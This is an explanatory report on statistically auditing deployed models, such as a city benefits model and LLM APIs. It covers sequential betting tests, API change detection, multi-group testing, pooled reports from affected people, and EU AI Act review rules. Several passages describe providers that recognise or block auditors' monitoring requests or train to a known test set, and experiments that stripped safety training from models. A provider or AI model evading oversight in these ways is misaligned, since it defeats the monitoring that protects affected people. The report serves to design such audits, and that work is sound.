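These results are a good reason to prefer betting to repeated ordinary tests, but they do not show that betting works better than other sequential methods, which Chugg and colleagues deliberately left out of the comparison. The experiments also used standard datasets whose true outcomes were known, but an auditor of a benefits model usually does not know them.

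### When a fair model becomes unfair

A model may treat both groups alike for a year and then become unfair after retraining. The betting test can be slow to detect this, because an auditor who keeps staking 0.3 on a fair model usually loses money. A gain of 30 per cent followed by a loss of 30 per cent turns €1 into €0.91. If 60 per cent of both groups pass, the auditor's wealth typically falls to about one cent after 200 pairs. If group B's rate then drops to 45 per cent, the auditor has to win back those losses before getting close to €20.

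Chugg and colleagues' adjustable stake reduces the problem because it stays close to zero while the groups do equally well. They prove that the test then takes about as long to detect a change as it would from a fresh start, apart from constant factors. But those factors could matter a lot to a city with only a few hundred applicants a month. The guarantee also requires the gap to persist. If a faulty update disadvantaged group B for six weeks and the provider then fixed it, the test might never detect the gap.

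Change-point methods forget old losses. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, adapt two classical procedures to betting. In the CUSUM version, the auditor tops the wealth up to €1 before any bet for which it has fallen below that amount:

*M*ₙ = max(*M*ₙ₋₁, 1) × (1 + *λ*(*a* − *b*))

In the Shiryaev–Roberts version, the auditor adds €1 before every bet. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) explains that this amounts to starting a new game at every step and adding up the winnings.

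The disadvantage is that an auditor who keeps receiving free money will eventually get rich by luck. The 5 per cent limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm no longer holds, so statisticians measure the average time until a false alarm instead. Shin and colleagues prove that with a threshold of 1/*α* this average is at least 1/*α* observations. A threshold of €20 would guarantee an average of only 20 pairs before a false alarm, which is useless for a monthly audit, while a threshold of €1,000 guarantees at least 1,000.

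The table gives the approximate number of pairs needed after group B's rate drops, with the stake fixed at 0.3.

| Fair pairs before the change | Betting, threshold €20 | CUSUM, threshold €1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 134 | 309 |
| 200 | 336 | 309 |
| 1,000 | 1,145 | 309 |

Betting is therefore better for a new model, and CUSUM for one that has been fair for a long time. Shin and colleagues demonstrated their method, with a threshold of 1,000, on the results of the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team. The method detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

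If the city's log shows that a new version arrived on 1 June, the auditor can also start a new betting game that day. But the auditor has to divide the permitted false-alarm rate among the games, or frequent restarts, like repeated tests, will push the overall chance of a false alarm above that limit.

### Detecting that a model has changed

Testing whether a model is unfair is different from testing whether it has changed. If the benefits model favoured group A by 15 points in both January and June, a fairness test should raise an alarm and a change test should not. If retraining changed who was checked but left both groups' rates the same, only the change test should raise an alarm.

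*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that uses betting to look for changes in one kind of behaviour, such as toxicity. The auditor sends the same prompts to the approved model and the current one, and software scores each answer for that behaviour. A small neural network, trained on earlier scores, bets on the difference between the models. A tolerance *ε* makes each bet slightly less favourable, so small changes don't trigger an alarm.

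Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models by training them further, and saved ten versions of each along the way. With up to 2,000 answers per test, they detected the change in almost 80 per cent of cases even for the versions closest to the original. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5 per cent. In another experiment, they trained Meta's Llama 3 on unrelated tasks, and its answers became more toxic. The most toxic version had been trained on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes. It produced more toxic answers than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. This is a good reason to test again even after updates that the provider considers irrelevant to safety.

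After 100 samples, the same test distinguished Llama 3 from a model that translated much better in nearly every run. An alarm may therefore mean that a model has improved, so someone has to examine the answers before blaming the provider. The method can't reliably find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger. It also needs the approved model's answers, so the auditor has to collect and store plenty of them before the provider retires that model.

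Other methods check only whether a model has changed, which is much cheaper. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send a model the letter "x" and ask for one token, a word or part of a word. Some providers' interfaces (APIs) also return the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate even if the model stays the same, so the auditor compares their averages over time. In tests on 290 slightly altered models, the method rated a randomly chosen comparison involving a real change as more suspicious than one without a change about 91 per cent of the time. Checking a model every hour would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older, less accurate methods.

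Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 model services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights anyone can download. They asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed or explained them. None of the 37 is therefore a proven substitution, and new hardware can produce the same signs. Only 23 per cent of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities the test requires.

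A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the model's ordinary output. It searches for "border inputs", short prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token of the answer. With randomness set to its minimum, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on a border input it switches between the two. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie, and one of the two tokens then stops appearing.

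Too few samples would cause false alarms. If an unchanged model picks each of two tokens half the time, three tries will all produce the same token in a quarter of cases. Ten tries would reduce this to about 0.2 per cent. The researchers used three tries on each of five prompts and combined the results, which gave about 90 per cent accuracy on the same kind of measure, for $2.20 a year. They then monitored 53 services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

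These methods are harder to use when a provider replaces the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this by looking for individual answers that would be unusual for the promised model. Honest providers also change their outputs through undocumented settings, but these settings tend to shift all the answers together.

*KBF* (2026) tests whether companies that resell access to other firms' models have substituted a different model, using questions at the limits of the genuine model's knowledge. It caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. However, so few comparisons are compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 17 per cent. The method also requires access to the genuine model, so it can't show whether the original provider has changed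 it.

For the benefits model, the weekly check on stored applications already serves this purpose. The cheap methods are more useful if the city uses a chatbot to answer applicants' questions. An auditor can use a daily check to decide when to pay for a full test, but still needs to run regular fairness tests, because a model can become unfair when the mix of applicants changes.

### Testing many groups

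Amsterdam's model disadvantaged some groups that the city had not compared, so an auditor should test more than two groups. Each added comparison is another chance of a false alarm. The usual Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, the threshold rises from €20 to €200, and the auditor in the earlier example would need about 237 pairs instead of 134.

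Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, examine other ways to combine the evidence. The auditor can average the wealth from all the games or multiply the amounts together. Multiplying works well if many groups show a problem, because small winnings compound. If only one group does, losses in the other games can wipe out its winnings. Their "balanced" test averages the two results.

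In simulations with 250 groups and a permitted false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, when three-quarters of the groups had a problem, the product and balanced tests usually needed fewer than 50 steps to detect it. When very few groups had a problem, the product test had found nothing after 1,000 steps, while the balanced test was about as fast as the Bonferroni test. The pattern was similar for a medical-imaging model tested on ten groups of images.

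The balanced test is less suitable for a benefits office than these results suggest. Multiplying the wealth is safe only if the games are independent, and a single mother would count in the games for both women and single parents, so one unlucky run of cases could enter the product twice. An alarm from the balanced test also means only that at least one group has a problem, but the council needs to know which. The Bonferroni test is slower when problems are widespread, but it identifies the group and works even if groups overlap.

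Zhou and colleagues allow auditors to choose the next group after seeing earlier results, so an auditor can also investigate something noticed during the audit. Suppose the target is that the model should be right about at least 90 per cent of every sizeable group, and the auditor bets that it is right about only 70 per cent of the chosen group. Each mistake then multiplies the auditor's wealth by 3, and each correct result multiplies it by about 0.78. Six mistakes in 20 cases turn €1 into about €21.60, which is enough to reject the claim that the model meets the target. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 20 observations were also sometimes enough.

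An audit that finds no problems is much weaker evidence than one that finds some, since the auditor may have looked in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues show that a pass can certify a model for all sizeable groups if the auditor's search would eventually find any group the model fails, but they warn against such claims when the auditor is weak. A council should therefore ask which groups an auditor examined before relying on a pass.

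### Providers that recognise the auditor

All these methods assume that the auditor gets the same treatment as everyone else. In their study of log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues warn that a provider could recognise monitoring requests and keep giving the old answers only to those. They did not observe this, and they think the risk to a provider's reputation would deter it. But in September 2025 they noticed that OpenAI had begun to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked their one-token requests. There is no evidence that OpenAI was trying to stop monitoring, but the change shows how easily a provider can interfere with it.

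A provider can also cheat without recognising the auditor, by making sure its model does well on a known set of questions. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the questions regularly or giving qualified outsiders access to secret ones, though they accept that neither would fully solve the problem.

The weekly check of the benefits model is particularly easy for the provider to recognise because it reuses the same 200 invented applications. New applications each week would be harder to spot, but the auditor would have no old scores to compare. If an independent custodian holds a copy of the approved model, the auditor can write new applications each week, send them through the city's ordinary channel, have the custodian score them on the stored copy, and compare the results. The fairness test is safer still if it uses real applicants, because the provider can't give the auditor special treatment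 without also giving it to those applicants.

Change detection can fail even with secrecy. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that Will Cai and colleagues tested several methods against providers trying to avoid detection. They concluded that software alone cannot reliably detect subtle substitutions.

### Missing outcomes

The auditor needs only the system's decisions to compare the share of people in each group who pass without a check. But if applications from group B contain more errors, a lower pass rate for that group may be justified. To find out whether the model wrongly flags group B more often, the auditor has to know which applications were correct, and the city doesn't know that for applications it never checked.

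Chugg and colleagues' method can correct for data that over-represent some people by giving more weight to cases that had a small chance of selection. It can't help if that chance was zero, so if the city never checks applications below the cut-off, no statistical method can recover the error rate among them without further assumptions. Random checks avoid this problem, but the rarer they are, the smaller the auditor's bets have to be and the longer the audit takes.

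The auditor can also build a collection of past applications that reviewers have examined carefully, and run each new version of the model on it. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) studies audits of this kind, in which the auditor goes through a fixed pool of cases one at a time and stops when the evidence is strong enough. It also examines tests based on the model's scores, which contain more information than its decisions, but treats them as substitutes for a test of the decisions. A benefits model might give group B only slightly higher scores and still send far more of that group's members for checks, if many of them are near the cut-off.

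A fixed collection of test cases becomes less representative as the applicants change, and it doesn't show how officers treat people whom the model flags. Complaints can provide some of the missing information, and auditors can apply similar sequential tests to them.

### Contracts that restrict testing

An auditor with a sound method may still lack permission to use it. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies they examined restrict benchmarking in their terms of service, though only Cohere does so explicitly. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) prohibit using their services to compete with them, and those clauses could plausibly cover benchmarking. A court might well agree that a university measuring bias isn't building a rival product, but few researchers can afford to litigate the question.

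The risk of losing access is real. In July 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case doesn't show that Anthropic would treat an academic auditor the same way.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour that would protect people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. That period should begin only when the test ends, because a provider notified earlier could prepare for the test. A ban on commercial purposes could exclude professional auditors, including those New York employers must hire, unless the law distinguishes being paid for an audit from using the results to build a competing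 product.

A provider could still close the account of an auditor who is protected from lawsuits. The city can address this in its contract by requiring the provider to allow unannounced tests through the city's account, let the auditor publish the results, and keep the service running while the parties argue about them.

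## Collecting reports from affected people

An auditor may need the provider's permission to test a benefits model, but an applicant can report a lost payment without permission. A single report can't show whether the case is part of a pattern, so someone has to collect and compare reports.

### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues, who discussed the complaints about GPT-4o, call their solution aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular system report experiences they think were harmful. An administrator combines the reports as they arrive, and decides beforehand which results will lead it to act. When Dai and colleagues revised their proposal in June 2026, they knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI systems.

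People can submit reports even if they don't use the system. A scheme for a chatbot might accept reports from relatives who notice that a user has stopped taking medicine. A scheme for the benefits model might accept reports from applicants, their partners and the advisers who help them with the form.

The provider, the deployer or an outsider can run the scheme. A provider knows when it changed the model and can fix it, but it can ignore the results or keep them secret. A deployer can change how its staff use the system and put pressure on the provider. One hospital system, for example, has collected clinicians' notes about mistakes by an AI scribe, which writes up medical appointments. An outside body, such as a regulator or a charity, can't change the model and sees little beyond the reports, but it can go to the press or to court. It may also run out of money. Dai and colleagues note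 that foundations fund many outside auditors, and that some tools these auditors built, such as the browser extension UberCheats, no longer exist.

The city would be a poor choice to collect reports about the benefits model, because it would be collecting evidence against itself. An ombudsman with the right to read the city's change log would be better.

How the administrator combines reports depends on what they contain. If each report gives the person's age, sex and household type, a statistical test can show whether one group reports unusually often. Free-text reports take more interpretation. The hospital grouped similar notes to look for recurring errors that might endanger patients.

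The scheme differs from a suggestion box because it includes a commitment to act. For example, the ombudsman might promise to inform the council within two weeks if any group's share of the reports is more than 1.5 times its share of applicants. This promise binds only the ombudsman, and as Dai and colleagues acknowledge, a developer may still do nothing about the problem.

### Complaints, incident lists and bug bounties

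Most existing schemes deal with reports one at a time. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. A customer may get a refund this way, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that came from analysing the complaints together. Academics have found worrying patterns in the same database, so the data could have supported such action. Applicants need a scheme that resolves individual cases as well as one that analyses reports together, since a statistical finding doesn't restore anybody's payment. The city's complaints desk could handle each case as usual and send a copy to the ombudsman.

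Lists of AI incidents are useful for learning what can go wrong, but nobody can use them to work out how often one city's model harms people. The AI Incident Database mostly collects news events involving any AI system, such as New Orleans police using banned facial recognition software. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor that gathers news headlines. The number of entries in these lists depends on what journalists cover, and few entries concern the same system.

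Bug bounties reward people who find faults, which the company then usually fixes one by one. They work well when one person can demonstrate the fault, for example with a prompt that makes a chatbot reveal private data, but not when the fault is a difference in how the system treats groups of applicants.

Combined evidence has sometimes had more influence. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. It found that a disproportionate share of these videos had been recommended by YouTube, and that people who didn't speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything. FairFare pooled data on rideshare drivers' pay. Drivers used the results to organise, and the findings also influenced legislation. Both projects set out to measure something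 specific among volunteers, so they are only partial evidence for an open reporting scheme.

Social media can also combine reports, but unreliably. Around the time of the GPT-4o complaints, Reddit users described people close to them developing "spiritual delusions" after long exchanges with ChatGPT. Magazines covered the stories, but Dai and colleagues found no post from OpenAI that explicitly addressed them. They speculate that individual stories were less persuasive than many similar complaints at once, but acknowledge that the problem was also harder to fix than a faulty update.

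### The US vaccine reporting system

The established model for these proposals is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Patients can report any health problem after a vaccination, and manufacturers and health professionals have reporting duties. CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* calls this passive surveillance because it relies on people sending in reports. Officials look for problems that people report unusually often. They must then investigate these by other means, because some people would have fallen ill without the vaccine.

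In early 2021, doctors published case studies of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Only later analyses, including one of VAERS reports, established that the extra risk was concentrated in young men.

Changes to a reporting system can make its figures hard to compare over time. Until May 2025, the public VAERS files contained only the first report for each patient, vaccine and dose. The CDC then added secondary reports, so the number of entries would rise even if no more people had been ill. The FDA has also launched a new platform to replace VAERS and two of its other databases, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*.

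In October 2026, the US health department announced further changes to vaccine injury research and reporting (HHS (2026)), including reimbursing doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado (2026), *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). The physician Jake Scott argued in a CIDRAP opinion piece, *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, that the new system would produce worse evidence. Payment may well lead doctors to report real injuries they used to leave out. But it will probably also increase the number of reports even if the vaccines stay the same, and groups that see doctors more often may then appear to suffer more side effects.

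### Comparing a group's reports with its size

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that accounts for such differences in reporting. The administrator compares a group's share of the reports, *s*, with its share of the affected population, *p*. The administrator flags the group once there is strong evidence that *s*/*p* exceeds a chosen threshold, *β*.

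Suppose 10,000 people apply for benefits, 2,000 of them single parents, and the ombudsman receives 500 reports of wrongful checks, 175 of them from single parents. Single parents make up 20 per cent of applicants but file 35 per cent of reports, so the ratio of their share of reports to their share of applicants, *s*/*p*, is 1.75. The model may be harming them more often, or they may be more willing to report.

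To separate these explanations, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio, *ρ*, as the probability that someone reports divided by the probability that the system harms them:

*ρ* = P(report) ÷ P(harm)

For a group *G*, the ratio is *ρ*<sub>G</sub> = P(report | *G*) ÷ P(harm | *G*). It can be greater than 1, because people the system hasn't harmed may also report.

The administrator wants to know the group's relative risk, RR, which is its rate of harm divided by the average rate. Rearranging the two definitions to give the rates of harm, and dividing one by the other, gives

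RR = [P(report | *G*) ÷ P(report)] ÷ [*ρ*<sub>G</sub> ÷ *ρ*]

By Bayes' rule, the first bracket equals P(*G* | report) ÷ P(*G*), which is *s*/*p*. If *s*/*p* is at least *β*, and the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most *b* times the average, then

RR ≥ *β*/*b*

If single parents over-report by at most 25 per cent, *b* is 1.25, and their risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

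The same result follows from counting people. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 600 of the 10,000 applicants. With 500 reports, *ρ* is about 0.83, so the ratio for single parents is at most 1.04. Since single parents filed 175 reports, the model must have wrongly flagged at least 168 of them, or 8.4 per cent, compared with 6 per cent of all applicants. The ombudsman doesn't need to know how many applicants were wrongly flagged in total, because that number cancels out.

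The average includes the single parents themselves. Among the other 8,000 applicants, the model wrongly flagged at most 432, or 5.4 per cent, so single parents were wrongly flagged at a rate at least 1.56 times that of everyone else. A council whose limit compares a group with other applicants should use this ratio.

These calculations treat the shares as exact, but a group's share of a few hundred reports also varies by chance. Dai and colleagues therefore use anytime-valid tests, including a betting test with a separate account for each group. Each report from a group increases that group's account, and every other report reduces it. For ten groups, the threshold is €200, as it was for the auditor.

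The choice of *β* greatly affects how long this takes. The table assumes that single parents will send 40 per cent of reports in the long run, that *b* is 1.25, and that the ombudsman always chooses the best stake.

| Threshold *β* | Relative risk that a flag implies | Approximate number of reports needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | At least 1.0 | 100 |
| 1.5 | At least 1.2 | 235 |
| 1.75 | At least 1.4 | 980 |

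At the lowest threshold, the ombudsman gets an early warning, but over-reporting alone could explain it. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low threshold and raising it, which is statistically valid even when the same reports are reused. They also note that if two groups are harmed equally, the test will usually flag the larger one first.

### The vaccine and mortgage experiments

Dai and colleagues first applied the method to VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis after a COVID-19 vaccine, in the order they arrived. They divided people by age and sex into 29 groups and accepted a 10 per cent risk of a false alarm. They set *β* at 2, assuming that unaffected people in any group would report at no more than twice the whole population's average rate. Under that assumption, a group that exceeded the threshold had to include some people with real myocarditis.

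The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. With the threshold *β* set to 3, it flagged them on 5 April, after 80 reports. Across this test and two others, with thresholds from 2 to 3, the number of reports needed to flag this group ranged from 34 to 111. The betting test flagged males aged 12 to 17 later, after 241 reports at the lowest threshold. US regulators did not authorise vaccination for 12-to-15-year-olds until May.

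Later medical studies confirmed the risk to young men that the test had found. But Dai and colleagues knew to look for myocarditis. An administrator monitoring 100 possible side effects would have to use a higher threshold for each, which would increase the number of myocarditis reports needed by about 80 per cent, to roughly 110. A flag at that point would still have been useful.

The mortgage experiment, which was harder, used 2019 data on about 183,000 people whom three large US lenders had refused a loan, in 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. Journalists at The Markup had already found racial disparities in that year's approvals. A refusal counted as harm if the applicant had a healthy level of debt relative to income.

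Dai and colleagues had no real reports, so they simulated three patterns of reporting. In the first, financially healthy people were the most likely to report a refusal. In the second, everyone reported, including people whom the lenders had good reason to refuse. In the third, people with the worst finances were the most likely to report. The table gives the average number of reports before the betting test flagged a group, with that group's true relative risk in brackets.

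| *β* | Healthy applicants report most | Everyone reports | Struggling applicants report most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

Misleading reports made the alarm come sooner, and it usually identified a less badly affected group. At the highest threshold, one of the 100 runs with the most reliable reporters had not produced an alarm after 40,000 reports.

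On average, the flagged groups had been harmed far more often than other applicants, but the mathematics didn't guarantee this. When everyone reported, one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.3 times the average. Even with *β* at 1.8, the bound for such a group is 1.8 ÷ 2.3, or about 0.78, so the group could have been harmed less often than average.

The 10 per cent limit on false alarms has the same weakness. It limits the chance of flagging a group whose share of reports doesn't really exceed the threshold, but a group can exceed the threshold without suffering more harm. Dai and colleagues give the average risk of the groups flagged first, and that figure could hide a few alarms about groups that were no worse off than average. In one case, a faster but less rigorous test flagged groups with an average relative risk of only 1.05. The figures for the thresholds on either side were 1.47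 and 1.58, so the 1.05 may be a misprint.

### People who stay silent

If a group under-reports, the bound still holds and any flag is still sound, but the test may never flag the group. Suppose the model harms single parents at twice the average rate, and their report-to-incidence ratio is half the average. They will send the share of reports expected for a group of their size, and the ombudsman will see nothing unusual however long the scheme runs. An absence of flags is therefore poor evidence that the model treats everyone alike.

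Some people won't report because they don't know that an algorithm was involved. If awareness is equally low in every group, the test only takes longer. If it is lower in one group, that group's problems may stay hidden. Article 86 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, gives people affected by certain high-risk systems the right to have the deployer explain to them the system's role in a decision. But someone who doesn't suspect that a system was involved is unlikely to ask. The ombudsman can avoid this problem by inviting reports about letters and payments. An applicant can then quote "change 7" from a letter without knowing that it refers to a version of a model.

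Fear of reporting is harder to deal with, and the test cannot detect it. People who depend on the city for their income may worry that a complaint will lead to another check, and migrants may worry about their residence status. It should help to let people report to an ombudsman who keeps their names from the welfare office, and to let advisers report for their clients.

The ombudsman could also phone a random sample of people the model flagged and ask what happened and whether they reported it. Comparing the answers between groups would give a rough estimate of *b*, which the reports alone can't provide. The calls would also uncover some unreported harm.

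### Coordinated false reports

The method allows for exaggeration only up to the assumed value of *b*. Suppose the ombudsman has 400 honest reports, 80 of them from single parents, which matches their 20 per cent share of applicants. If a campaign persuades 100 more single parents to send false reports, their share of reports rises to 36 per cent and *s*/*p* to 1.8. The test would correctly show that single parents were over-represented among the reports, but the ombudsman would be wrong to conclude that the model had harmed them.

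False reports can also hide harm. In the earlier example, single parents sent 175 of 500 reports. If other people added 200 false ones, the single parents' share would fall from 35 to 25 per cent, and *s*/*p* would fall from 1.75 to 1.25.

A reference number on each letter offers some protection, because the ombudsman can accept only one report per letter and reject any report without a valid number. Someone with a genuine letter can still lie about what happened next, so the ombudsman should check a random sample of reports against the case files before going to the council. Dai and colleagues' mortgage simulation included many reports from people the lenders had not harmed, but none from a group trying to manipulate the result.

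### Unknown population shares

The test requires the group's share of the population, and an error in that share directly affects the result. If single parents were 25 per cent of applicants instead of 20, and made 35 per cent of reports, the ratio of the two shares would fall from 1.75 to 1.4, and the bound on their relative risk would fall from 1.4 to 1.12. The share should also be measured among applicants. Single parents' share of the city's residents would be misleading if they apply for benefits more often than other people.

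Dai and colleagues say that standard statistical techniques can handle estimated shares, and that the test can be adapted to shares that change over time. In the vaccine experiment, they had separate coverage figures for age and sex, so they multiplied the two. This is accurate only if men make up the same proportion of vaccinated people at every age.

For a benefits model, the city usually knows applicants' ages and household types but may not know their ethnicity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends a legal basis to deployers for using such sensitive data, in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary, to detect and correct bias. This makes it easier for a city to establish the shares lawfully, but it still needs accurate data.

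### Reports about different versions

Suppose the January version of the model treated single parents badly and the May version doesn't. If the ombudsman combines all the reports, old complaints may make the May version look unfair. A long period of fair treatment can also delay an alarm about a bad update. Sorting reports by the date they arrive doesn't solve this, because someone may report in July about a letter from March.

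The basic method doesn't separate versions, but Dai and colleagues point out that a group need not be demographic. In their example, a vaccine administrator could define groups by manufacturing batch to find a faulty one. The ombudsman could similarly use the entry number on each letter to define a group such as "single parents scored by the May version", then compare that group's share of reports with its share of all the applications scored.

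Splitting the groups by version means a longer wait. If *β* is 1.5 and single parents send 40 per cent of reports, the test needs about 235 reports to flag them without the split. Splitting all ten groups evenly between two versions doubles the number of accounts and halves the size of each group. If both versions are equally bad, the ombudsman would need about 660 reports to flag single parents under either one. The split may be impossible for a chatbot that changes without notice, because users can't say which version they used.

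### Article 85 of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the AI Act can also complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces it (Article 85, as reproduced by Eduverse). *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, interprets this as requiring no particular interest or legal standing. A tenants' association could therefore complain about the benefits model even if the model had never scored any of its members. The European Commission's *Recital 170* adds that existing remedies remain available, so an applicant can still appeal or go to court.

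The authority's duties are much weaker. It must take complaints into account in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures. Article 85 does not oblige it to investigate a particular complaint, reply with a decision, order a remedy, or combine complaints and look for patterns, although national law may add duties.

Article 85 refers to an older EU regulation on product safety. That regulation's chapter *Organisation, Activities and Obligations of Market Surveillance Authorities* requires authorities to have a procedure for following up complaints. When deciding what to check, they must also consider factors including consumer complaints, possible hazards and a company's past record. A complaint can therefore raise a system's priority without leading to an inspection.

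The European Commission's AI Office has set up an online complaint form for the AI systems that it alone supervises, such as those built into very large online platforms. Affected individuals, companies and public interest groups can all use it, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* says that complainants will get a reference number, and that the office will tell them if their complaint is outside its remit. Complaints about other systems go to national authorities, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. A complaint about a city's benefits model would normally fall in this second group.

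Complainants have to identify themselves on the AI Office's form. The Office also has an anonymous channel, but only for people with a professional connection to a provider or deployer, which excludes ordinary users. A complaint also has to concern an infringement of the AI Act, so the form doesn't cover a household that loses a payment because of a lawful but badly designed procedure. The EU has also postponed the Act's deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 or later, which limits what people can report until then.

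An ombudsman's reporting scheme can accept such cases without evidence that anyone broke the law. If the reports suggest an infringement, a tenants' association could submit the combined evidence under its own name, so no applicant has to come forward. An authority would find a pattern across 500 reports harder to overlook than one person's lost payment, but Article 85 would still let it prioritize other work.

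## Rules on when a change requires a new review

A review trigger is a date, event or measured threshold at which someone must assess a system again. The city's log entry for the May version already sets a date for the next assessment, 1 September. The city could also require a review whenever someone changes the system or a measurement crosses a limit.

### One year of changes

Suppose the city tries all three for a year, starting on 1 June with the May version. It reviews the system on 1 September and 1 March. It also reviews the system before anyone installs a new version or changes the cut-off or the payment rule. It holds another review after any month in which the model flags more than 25 per cent of applications, compared with about 20 per cent at the start.

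| Change | Fixed dates | Events | Threshold of 25 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June: a manager lowers the cut-off, and the model now flags 28 per cent of applications | Review on 1 September, 11 weeks later | Review before the change, if the manager knows the rule | Review after July, the first full month |
| 1 October: the provider changes how the model treats irregular wages and tells nobody | Review on 1 March, five months later | No review | No review, because few applicants have irregular wages |
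| November: a large employer closes, and many more young people apply | Review on 1 March | No review, because nobody changed the system | Review only if the model flags many more people overall |
| From January: officers stop reading flagged files before they write | Review on 1 March | No review | No review, because the model flags as many people as before |
| 10 March: the provider announces a retrained version | Review on 1 September, almost six months later | Review before the change | Review only if the new version flags many more people |

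Only the event rule leads to a review before anyone is harmed, but somebody has to recognise the change and report it. A review on a fixed date doesn't depend on that, so it is the best protection against gradual changes among officers and applicants. However, a review on 1 March will reveal the officers' new habit only if someone samples the letters, and it will miss the version that arrives nine days later.

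A threshold doesn't require anyone to admit to a change either, but it covers only what the city measures. The weekly check on 200 stored applications could act as a second threshold. It would probably detect the October update if some of those applicants have irregular wages.

Adding thresholds can also lead to reviews triggered by chance, especially when groups are small. The city might review the model after any month in which it wrongly flags single parents more than 1.25 times as often as other applicants. The city receives about 133 applications a month from single parents and 533 from other people. If the model wrongly flagged 6 per cent of both groups in the long run, chance alone would trigger a review in about one month in four. By contrast, chance would push the share of applications flagged from 20 to above 25 per cent in only about one month in 1,000. For small groups, the city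 should use several months of data or an anytime-valid test.

Facchini recommends tying new audits to changes in the model instead of to a fixed interval such as New York City's one year. This makes sense when a provider can replace the model at any time. But audits triggered only by model changes would have missed three of the five changes in the table, so the city should keep the fixed dates as well.

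### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a new review mainly when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". Before a provider can sell such a system, it must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

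According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a substantially modified system requires a new conformity assessment, even if only the current deployer keeps using it. The benefits model would probably be covered, since the Commission's *AI Act* overview lists some uses that control access to essential public services as high-risk.

The wording leaves some doubt about how much evidence of a problem is needed. Under Article 3, the change must actually affect compliance, but Recital 128 refers to any change that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system or software architecture. If a possible effect is enough, the provider should reassess the model because the October update changed how it handles wages. Otherwise, the provider might first have to test the model to find out whether it needs reassessment.

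For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. The recital describes such learning as automatic adaptation, whereas the provider's engineers retrain the benefits model. However, the general definition also excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned, so the provider could include annual retraining in the first assessment.

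*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the European regulation think tank CERRE, points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, which affects who will have to reassess the system later. The paper's series received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. The paper also argues that planned changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. On that view, a plan to "retrain the model every year" would not excuse a version that wrongly flags twice as many people.

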